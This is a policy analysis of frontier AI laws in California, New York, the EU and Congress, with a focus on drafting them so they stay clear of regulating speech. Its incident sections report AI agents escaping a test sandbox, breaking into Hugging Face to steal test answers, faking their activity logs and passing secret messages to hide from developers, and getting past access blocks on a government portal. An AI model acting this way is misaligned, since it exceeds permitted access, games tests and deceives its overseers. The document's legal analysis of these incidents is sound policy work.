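
Since early 2025, American officials have accused the EU of exporting censorship. At an AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said the United States would not let American AI become a tool for authoritarian censorship. In July, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the EU of using the Digital Services Act to make platforms censor Americans. The Commission rejected the accusation, saying the act protects free expression and does not require platforms to remove lawful posts.

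That exchange was mainly about social media, whereas the US administration's complaint about the Code was that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The Commission calls the Code voluntary, and Meta's refusal shows that a large company can decline to sign. But the advantages of signing make the choice less free, since Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

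The charge that the Code exports censorship is more plausible than its wording suggests. The Code does not list opinions that a model must avoid, and it applies only to models on the European market. But training a model is expensive, so a developer will usually sell the same one everywhere. If the developer trains that model to refuse certain political requests to satisfy the AI Office, American users will get the same refusals. A filter that checks answers separately from the model could apply only in Europe. The Code lets the developer choose between these methods, so the effect on Americans depends largely on the developer.

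### Why European law permits more

Europe also protects free speech, through Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and a similar guarantee in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

Article 10 allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as public safety or protecting the rights of others. A European court therefore asks whether a restriction is proportionate to its purpose, rather than presuming, as an American court usually would, that a rule about content is invalid.

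In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. The British government had argued that the ban kept wealthy groups from dominating political debate. American courts generally do not accept equalising political influence as a reason to restrict spending on political speech.

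The European approach has limits as well. A Ukrainian lawyer, Sergiy Salov, passed around a few copies of a forged newspaper that falsely reported the death of a presidential candidate. Ukraine convicted him, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005) that the conviction violated Article 10. A European law as broad as AB 2839, California's ban on deceptive election content, might also violate it. A duty to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale manipulation is much easier to defend in Europe because it doesn't punish speakers and lets the company choose its precautions.

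### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

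The first cases are about hacking. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for more information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as the first test of the rules. The questions cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

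*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

Neither incident involved manipulation, so these cases will not show how strictly the Commission intends to enforce that part of the Code. OpenAI's missing tiers would be an obvious place to start enforcing it. If the AI Office asked for them, it would have to say what counts as an adequate measure of manipulation, and the company could challenge that standard in the EU's courts.

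Changes to the Act have so far not addressed this question. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that would mainly delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and would not narrow the definition of systemic risk.

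## Speech politics in federal AI policy, and whether narrow bills were spared

American officials who accuse Europe of censoring AI have made a similar charge against American states. President Trump has signed two executive orders that treat the politics of a model's answers as a federal concern, and the second cites Colorado's discrimination law as an example of a bad state law. Neither order names SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Critics have seldom accused the frontier laws of censorship, but they have attacked them over cost, the influence of large AI companies and the prospect of 50 different state regimes. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would override the frontier laws before almost any other state AI law, because they regulate how companies develop models.

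### Two orders on what models say

Trump signed the first order on July 23, 2025. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy a model only if its developer followed two principles:

- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
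- Ideological neutrality: the model does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and its developer does not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them.

One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them. A vendor can show that it complies by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt. If the vendor breaks the contract's terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

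The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, so an agency can generally choose a model whose answers it prefers. A law that imposed the neutrality principle on every chatbot would be much harder to defend, because officials would have to decide which answers were ideological. In his order, Trump accepts part of this point by advising federal caution about regulating how privately sold models work. But a developer that sells the same model to all its customers might change it for everyone to keep its federal contracts.

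The second order, of December 11, 2025, is about state laws. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump makes three complaints: that companies face a patchwork of 50 regimes, that some states make them "embed ideological bias within models", and that some state laws reach beyond state borders. Colorado's is the only state law he names. The order gave four agencies work to do:

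- The Justice Department had to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and make the states on it ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

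The last of these relies on an unusual theory. Suppose a lender's model estimates that an applicant has a 70 percent chance of repaying a loan, and a state law forces the lender to raise the figure to 80 percent to reduce a disparity between groups. On the administration's theory, giving customers the altered figure could be deceptive under federal law, so the lender could not obey both laws and the federal one would prevail. But the order does not define "truthful", and if the model learned from skewed data, 80 percent might be the more accurate estimate. A policy statement would also give only the commission's opinion, which would not bind a court.

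This theory applies poorly to SB 53 because the law does not regulate what a model answers. SB 53 is more likely to fall under another part of the order, which directed Commerce to list laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist mostly of disclosure and reporting duties, so they remain subject to that review even though they leave out misinformation and bias.

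The broadband penalty also applies to a whole state. If Commerce listed California because of its training-data law, the state could lose the money however carefully it had drafted SB 53. California is heavily exposed because it has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

The order's treatment of child safety suggests that whether a state AI law regulated speech was not the administration's main test for overriding it. Trump also asked his advisers to recommend a federal law overriding state AI laws, but told them to exempt lawful child-safety rules. He did not list frontier safety among the exemptions. Yet child-safety rules often govern what a chatbot may say to a teenager, which is much closer to speech regulation than a duty to test a model for weapons knowledge.

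### An unfinished review

The Justice Department set up its task force on January 9, 2026. In a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote that the other agencies had missed their deadlines (WLF (2026)). Commerce had still not published its list, so it had not said whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be on it.

Jung counts the Colorado case as the task force's first win, but the connection is less certain. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) point out in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the Justice Department's announcement did not mention the task force. The department's complaint also made no argument about interstate commerce, one of the grounds that Trump's order suggests.

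In a letter of February 19, 2026, House Republicans Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York asked Commerce to put Colorado's law and a frontier law, New York's RAISE Act, on the list (Evans, 2026). They objected that the RAISE Act would slow innovation and make New York a "de facto national regulator". They also said it required annual audits, a provision that may come from an early draft. They mentioned that Commerce was reviewing laws for consistency with the First Amendment, but made no speech argument in their paragraph on the RAISE Act.

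The letter is weaker evidence about SB 53. Both representatives wrote about laws in their own states, so their omission of California's law does not mean they approved of it.

In March 2026 the administration turned to Congress with the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers seven subjects, including free speech, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. In it, the administration asks Congress to stop the government from coercing AI developers and users over their speech. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, welcomed that request in a post reproduced by the conservative site PJ Media (2026).

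That request would restrain officials who pressure a company to change its chatbot's answers, so it gives little reason to oppose a frontier law that leaves those answers alone. Such a law can still conflict with other parts of the administration's framework. The framework asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It also asks Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, a request that PJ Media contrasts with the RAISE Act.

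### Comparing what happened to the laws

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Comparing them with three other bills helps separate the effect of their narrow subject from the effect of their light duties.

| Bill or law | Subject | Duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Catastrophic harm | Heavy | Vetoed after strong industry opposition |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm | Light | In force, with no known lawsuit |
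| RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm | Light | Takes effect in January 2027, with no known lawsuit |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Discrimination | Heavy | xAI and the Justice Department sued, and the state replaced it |
| California's AB 2013 | Training data | Light | xAI sued, but the law remains in force |

SB 1047 had a narrow subject but was still vetoed, and its opponents mostly objected to its duties and liability. xAI sued over AB 2013 even though the law imposes light duties, but the company was also trying to protect its trade secrets. SB 53 combines a narrow subject with light duties and lets developers redact trade secrets. Five cases are too few to show how much each feature contributed to the outcomes.

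Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state frontier bills moved away from liability and towards transparency after SB 1047, partly in response to the controversy over that bill. SB 1047 had already left out misinformation and bias, so this change in duties better explains why SB 53 met less resistance.

The law firm Cooley (2026) reported in April that state AI laws taking effect in 2026 and later had not yet been enforced. This may explain why some companies have not sued, since they might prefer to wait until they face a fine. It explains little about why xAI has not sued over SB 53, which has been in force for eleven months. xAI sued over AB 2013 three days before that law took effect, and over Colorado's law almost twelve weeks before its duties were due to start.

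The small number of covered companies also explains less than it seems to. A law that applies to a handful of developers has few potential plaintiffs, but one is enough to bring a lawsuit, and xAI, which published a framework to comply with SB 53, has shown that it is willing to sue states. The number of covered companies matters more in politics, as it did in Colorado.

Industry practice is a stronger explanation. Anthropic supported SB 53, and several of its opponents already published safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing such frameworks, despite federal opposition to state frontier laws. A developer that sued over SB 53 would spend money and attract bad publicity to escape a duty it already largely meets.

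A law's subject matters most for accusations of censorship. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, wants a federal framework to distinguish child safety and transparency rules from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". This is the clearest sign that some of the president's supporters put disclosure laws in a different category from bias laws, though it is not an endorsement of SB 53. If SB 53 had also required developers to reduce bias, it would have belonged in both categories.

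### The attacks that narrow laws still drew

SB 53 became a top target in Washington immediately after Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. In October 2025, about two weeks after the signing, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to achieve "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would hurt smaller competitors. SB 53 is a poor example of this because it exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties. Critics could still worry that later amendments would lower the threshold for those duties.

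Sacks also accused Anthropic of using Democratic states such as California to bring in "woke AI" rules. SB 53 contains no such rule, but Anthropic's support for state regulation was enough for him to link the company to them. Narrow drafting gives a bill's defenders a good answer to such accusations but doesn't prevent them.

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in November 2025 when Leading the Future announced that it would campaign against him. The political spending group, backed by a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, complained that laws like his would create a patchwork and slow American innovation. Business groups had made the same complaints about SB 1047, and neither complaint depends on whether a bill regulates speech.

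Some conservatives alleged censorship, but in general terms. When Trump signed the December order, MRC Free Speech America (2025) accused state governments of "plotting to impose their censorship agenda" on American AI, and warned California and Colorado in its headline. California had also passed the election-deepfake laws that Judge Mendez struck down, so the accusation may not have been about SB 53. It still shows a limit to keeping subjects in separate bills, since a state's critics may judge all of its AI laws together.

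### Federal bills with the same narrow scope

Members of Congress have largely adopted the states' focus on catastrophe. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), joined by four other members from both parties, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, 2026).

The draft's frontier provisions closely follow the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They include the same 10^26 threshold and a similar definition of catastrophic risk, except that the harm need not arise from a single incident. This would widen the definition without adding a category of speech. For example, a model that stole small sums from many thousands of people could cross the $1 billion threshold without a dispute over whether the thefts were one incident.

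The draft is stricter than SB 53 in other ways. Large developers would have to hire a licensed independent auditor every six months, and an event could qualify as a critical safety incident before anyone was hurt. But the draft omits SB 53's duty to report a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's penalties may also be lighter, because it limits fines for a continuing violation to $1 million a day, while SB 53 sets no clear daily limit.

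The draft has a separate part on free speech, where Section 141 would require the Commerce Department to study how the government "encourages or pressures" AI companies to moderate content or limit expression, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The department would then recommend ways for people to seek redress for unlawful censorship. The study could cover an official's request that a company suppress an election rumour. On a broad reading, it could also cover the July 2025 procurement order, which gives developers a financial reason to change their models' answers.

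This technique is useful to drafters because the clause addresses the fear of censorship by limiting officials, without giving anyone new power over what models say. But a study has no legal force, so it would not protect a developer that came under pressure before Congress acted on the recommendations.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, is much broader. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it covers copyright and developers' liability and would repeal Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for users' posts. Repeal would start a separate dispute over online speech, and anyone who opposed repeal would also have to oppose any AI safety rules in the same bill.

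In July, members of both parties introduced a shorter bill in response to OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The scope of this power depends heavily on the definition of that phrase. If it covered harm to democracy, an official could try to shut down a chatbot over its political answers.

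By September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, Stan reports, citing Reuters. The government could block some unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. Cruz described the risks as biological or nuclear threats, a shorter list than California's.

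Cruz's role is some evidence that a narrow scope can win over opponents of AI regulation. In 2025 he proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. But he may also have joined the talks because they offered another chance to override those laws.

Transformer reported in December 2026 on three more proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, although the White House had asked Congress in its framework not to create a new one. The table compares them with the House and Senate drafts and a proposal from Anthropic.

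| Proposal | Harm or model covered | Main duty or power | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| House draft, June | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Frameworks, incident reports and audits | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| Senate draft, September | Catastrophic risks | Duty of care, and power to block models | Overrides state AI laws |
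| Anthropic's proposal, October | Imminent risk of harm above similar thresholds | Power to block models | Limits state regulation |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous frontier models | Evaluations and power to block, without binding safety standards | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Dangerous frontier models | Approval before release | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous frontier models, and their unintended actions against third parties | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

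The SAFE AI Act's liability rule needs the most care because a model's unintended "action" against someone could include writing a false and damaging statement about them as well as draining their bank account. A drafter who wants to exclude speech could define an action as operating software, machinery or an account, and leave false statements to existing defamation law.

#### Anthropic's proposal and its critics

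Politico obtained Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model's release if it found an imminent risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. A company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

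The word "imminent" makes this test much stricter than SB 53's, which covers foreseeable and material risks. Suppose evaluations show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but nobody is known to be trying. The risk is foreseeable, but the government would struggle to prove it is imminent. Requiring imminence would help the government defend a blocking order if it were challenged as a prior restraint, but it could also prevent the government from acting until it was too late. SB 53 can use a looser test because it only requires the developer to assess and disclose the risk.

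Critics on the right and the left objected to the threshold. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, asks in the conservative magazine The New American how many people must face death or serious injury before AI counts as a catastrophic threat. *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), from the left-wing British outlet Novara Media, makes the same point in its headline. Both headlines suggest the bill would do too little. A high threshold helps a drafter keep out speech and minor accidents, but it is easy to ridicule because it seems to imply that 50 deaths are acceptable. The criticism is fairer when the threshold limits the government's power to stop a model than when it determines which risks a company must write about.

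#### Which state laws Congress would override

The House draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models but spare general laws and laws about how people offer or use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the greatest effect on SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A law on how companies offer chatbots to children would be easier to preserve, and Colorado's new law on automated decisions would probably survive for the same reason.

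A state law that attaches duties to model development therefore avoids most questions about what a chatbot says, but it falls in the area where Congress most wants a single national rule. California would lose its power to enforce SB 53's development duties for three years, while its rules on chatbots' conversations with teenagers could largely continue.

Opposition to the House draft has also focused on this division of power. According to WLF, a House commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue", and its co-chair Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, denounced any attempt to override state laws. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was instead sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, which answers Foushee's objection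 but gives companies less of the uniformity they want.

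## Testing a draft against real and hypothetical cases

Drafters of the next frontier law, in Congress or in a state, can test a draft by applying it to specific cases. A useful set includes disasters the bill should cover, harms that belong in another law, and speech the drafter intends to leave unregulated. The table shows how four existing texts apply to eight such cases, assuming that each company and model is large enough for the law to apply. It uses Colorado's law as enacted in 2024, before the state replaced it.

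| Case | Catastrophic under SB 53? | Reportable incident under SB 53? | Colorado's 2024 law | SB 243 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent, and 60 people die | Yes | Yes | No | No | Named risk |
| The same, but a textbook already contained the help | No | No | No | No | Named risk |
| An agent breaches a government data portal but hurts nobody | No | Probably not | No | No | Evidence of a named risk |
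| An autonomous cyberattack destroys $1.2 billion of equipment | Yes | Yes | No | No | Named risk |
| Personalised falsehoods sway an election | No | No | No | No | Named risk |
| A teenager dies by suicide after long chatbot conversations | No | Probably not | No | Yes, for a companion chatbot | Provider must consider it |
| A hiring tool rejects one group more often | No | No | Yes, if the difference is unlawful | No | Provider must consider it |
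| A false story erases $2 billion of share value | No | No | No | No | Possibly manipulation |

The three American laws cover four of the eight cases, and each of those four falls under only one law. Of the other four, the textbook, the election and the share price all involve words that people read and act on, so leaving them out keeps the laws from regulating speech. The fourth, the data portal, involves an agent breaking into a computer. That isn't expression, so a drafter could cover it without regulating a model's answers.

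### The weapon and the textbook

SB 53 fits the nerve-agent attack better than it fits the other cases. The usual 15-day reporting deadline applies, but if the attacker still has some of the agent and more deaths are imminent, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

SB 53 excludes publicly available information from its definition of catastrophic risk. In the text AGORA reproduces, one category of critical safety incident is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so the exclusion also limits the duty to report incidents. If a chatbot helped someone kill sixty people, the developer could lawfully leave the deaths unreported because a textbook contained substantially the same help. The developer would also be the one to judge whether the help was substantially the same, perhaps while the police were still looking for the attacker.

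The exclusion is worth keeping for the duties to assess risks and publish the results, but it protects free speech much less when applied to confidential incident reports. A drafter could apply the exclusion only to assessments, and require a report whenever a frontier model helped with a listed weapon and somebody died. Investigators could then decide how much the model had added to the information in the book.

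### Two break-ins that hurt nobody

Two real incidents from 2026 resemble the data-portal case. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past repeated access blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. According to the AI Incident Database, officials said the agent opened nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal server. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September.

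The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, began as a test inside OpenAI. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. KQED reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

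SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. Three require death, bodily injury or a full catastrophe, so neither break-in qualifies under them. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It requires no injury but has three other conditions.

| Condition | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Probably | No sign of it |
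| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | Arguably | Yes |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Doubtful |

The Medicare breach does not meet the first condition, because the agent got past the Australian government's blocks and the category covers only the developer's own controls. An agent could break into any number of outside systems without falling into the category, as long as it never misled its developer.

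The Hugging Face case is a closer call. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote in the first legal analysis that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. But an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, published in late August, found that they had. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log is a very clear case of deceiving a developer.

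The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI much either. It covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would falsify records.

The remaining condition is an increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because the hack did limited damage and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to increase the risk. The faked logs weaken that objection somewhat, since they are evidence that the developer's monitoring can fail, which is different from a model becoming more capable. A lawyer could now reasonably argue that the incident was reportable.

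California's officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before the August investigation came out, but the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reading of the legislature's intention, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that amendments had narrowed some incident categories to events that "actually result in harm".

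Hugging Face could not have got around this by filing its own report of the attack. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the same definition applies to those reports.

#### What Europe caught

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, finds that the hack was reportable under the AI Act and that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. One likely difficulty is that the European definition also depends on an outcome. Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, lists the outcomes as death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious damage to property or the environment. An agent that enters a system and leaves it intact might cause none of these, so the break-in might not have to be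 reported. Europe's rules also cover manipulation and false content, but that broader coverage does not by itself give a government earlier warning.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A similar clause is worth including in an American bill, which would then be easier to defend as a demand for facts because companies would not have to accuse themselves.

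#### The other ways to reach the same conduct

A break-in that nobody has to report may still violate SB 53 if the developer broke its own frontier AI framework, because that violation doesn't require an injury. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in its risk framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Such disputes are hard to settle from outside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

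Attorney General Rob Bonta eventually turned to older laws, suing OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In the complaint, the state also says that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give details of every incident (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI responds that it published a technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that it is being singled out for a problem every major laboratory has.

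The state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a single failure to report. The state could sue alongside SB 53 partly because that law states that its duties add to those under other laws. A drafter should keep such a clause, because an industry group may ask for the frontier law to be the only one that applies.

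OpenAI now wants a stronger SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days and that none of them triggered the law. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. The damage was far below that bill's $500 million threshold, so he presumably meant its safeguards and audits.

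### The cases that turn on words

Ideally, the election, share price and teenager cases would each get a "no" in both SB 53 columns. Drafters can check their draft for any word that could change one of those answers to "yes".

In the teenager's case, that word is "control". SB 53 requires a developer to report a "loss of control" that causes even one death, but it defines neither that phrase nor "evading the control". If a company trains its model to refer suicidal users to a crisis line and the model instead encourages one of them to attempt suicide, a lawyer could argue that the company had lost control of it. A clause saying that a model does not evade control merely by breaking its developer's content policy should therefore cover "loss of control" too.

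SB 243 fits this case better, although it also has a gap. Its annual reports will count referrals to crisis services, so a death with no referral might never appear in them. General consumer law also applies, and two state attorneys general have responded to chatbot harms without needing a frontier law. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, Bonta said the company should work out how his death happened and verify users' ages. The Florida Attorney General has since sued under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, alleging among other things that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people into suicide.

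The equity exclusion and the closed list of model behaviours each keep the share-price case out of SB 53. This duplication is useful because a late amendment could remove a bill's only barrier without anyone noticing the effect on speech. Legislators rewrote much of SB 53 in its last weeks.

A slight change to the election case helps locate the boundary. If an agent breaks into a county's computers and deletes voter registrations, that is a cyberattack regardless of anyone's view of the candidates. SB 53 would probably still not cover it, because the damage would be well under $1 billion. A bill that made unauthorised access reportable would cover the deleted registrations but not the personalised falsehoods.

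The hiring tool belongs in a law about how employers use software. Even Europe, which asks frontier developers to consider discrimination, covers hiring mainly under its separate rules for high-risk systems. According to A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance on those rules gives discriminatory recruitment software as an example of a serious incident if it interferes with people's rights on a large scale.

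### Drafting faults and their repairs

The first four faults in this table allow a bill to regulate speech, and the last two leave dangerous conduct outside its scope. An undefined trigger can have either effect.

| Fault | Sign in the text | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended list | "Including", "such as" or "other grave harms" | Close the list, or limit the catch-all to physical injury a model causes by operating machinery or software |
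| Harm to "society" | A harm with no injured person and no damaged property | Name the injury or the damage |
| Agency power to add risks | "Any other risk the department designates" | Let the agency adjust technical details, and leave new harms to the legislature |
| State-chosen topics for disclosure | Headings such as bias, misinformation or social impact | Ask which tests the company ran on listed dangers, and what they found |
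| Undefined trigger | "Severe risk" or "loss of control" without a definition | Define the term by what the model does |
| Threshold that only a completed disaster can meet | "Causing" or "resulting in" in nearly every incident category | Add categories for specific events that require no harm |
| Exclusion that spreads | An incident definition that borrows the whole definition of catastrophic risk | Say which duties each exclusion applies to |

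Agency power is the hardest of these to get right because some of it is useful. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have narrow rulemaking authority, since the events worth reporting will change as officials learn more. But a later official could use the same authority to add election misinformation to the reportable events. A bill can guard against this by letting the agency decide what a report must contain and which technical events count, while barring any rule that makes a duty depend on the opinions in a model's output. The same precaution would suit the July bill on Homeland Security shutdowns, which OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026) calls the "AI Kill Switch Act".

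Even careful proposals often leave their triggers undefined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for tying evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions to "severe risk" without defining the term. It also notes that a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

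The disaster threshold undermines SB 53's purpose the most. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, and concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A reporting duty that begins after a catastrophe produces little of that evidence, because everybody will already know about it. Arnold and Llerena add that officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until they have a report, so those findings are poor conditions for requiring a report. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed.

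A drafter could add a category for incidents in which "a frontier model bypasses an access control on a computer system that neither its developer nor its user has authority to enter". This would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare portal cases. It would exclude the election falsehoods, the share-price story and the teenager's conversations, because no one has to read what the model wrote to apply it. It would also exclude authorised security tests.

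The downside is more paperwork, some of it about trivial events. If one company lost control of agents 80 times in testing, several companies could send the state hundreds of reports a year. The bill could require a quick notice when an agent enters an outsider's system and a quarterly summary of escapes that stayed inside the company. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports, partly because these reduce the temptation to rush an assessment before a release. But they warn that a company gains by assessing less if a duty applies only to risks it has assessed, so a summary duty needs a minimum standard for the assessments behind it.

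### A checklist for the draft

1. Underline every harm. Each one should involve injured people or damaged property.
2. Read the list of things a model must do to cause those harms, and close it. Check that no listed crime consists mainly of expressing an opinion.
3. For each duty, ask whether anyone must judge a model's answers to decide if the company complied. If so, rewrite the duty around tests or conduct, or move it to another bill.
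4. Limit disclosures to facts about the company's own models, and keep bias and misinformation out of the findings as well.
5. Look for any power to add harms by regulation, and return it to the legislature.
6. Read the incident definition on its own. At least one category should cover an agent that breaks into an outsider's computer and hurts nobody.
7. Run the eight cases. The election and the share price should come out "no", and the data portal should come out "yes, report it".
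8. Run them again after every amendment, including the ones that arrive in the final week.
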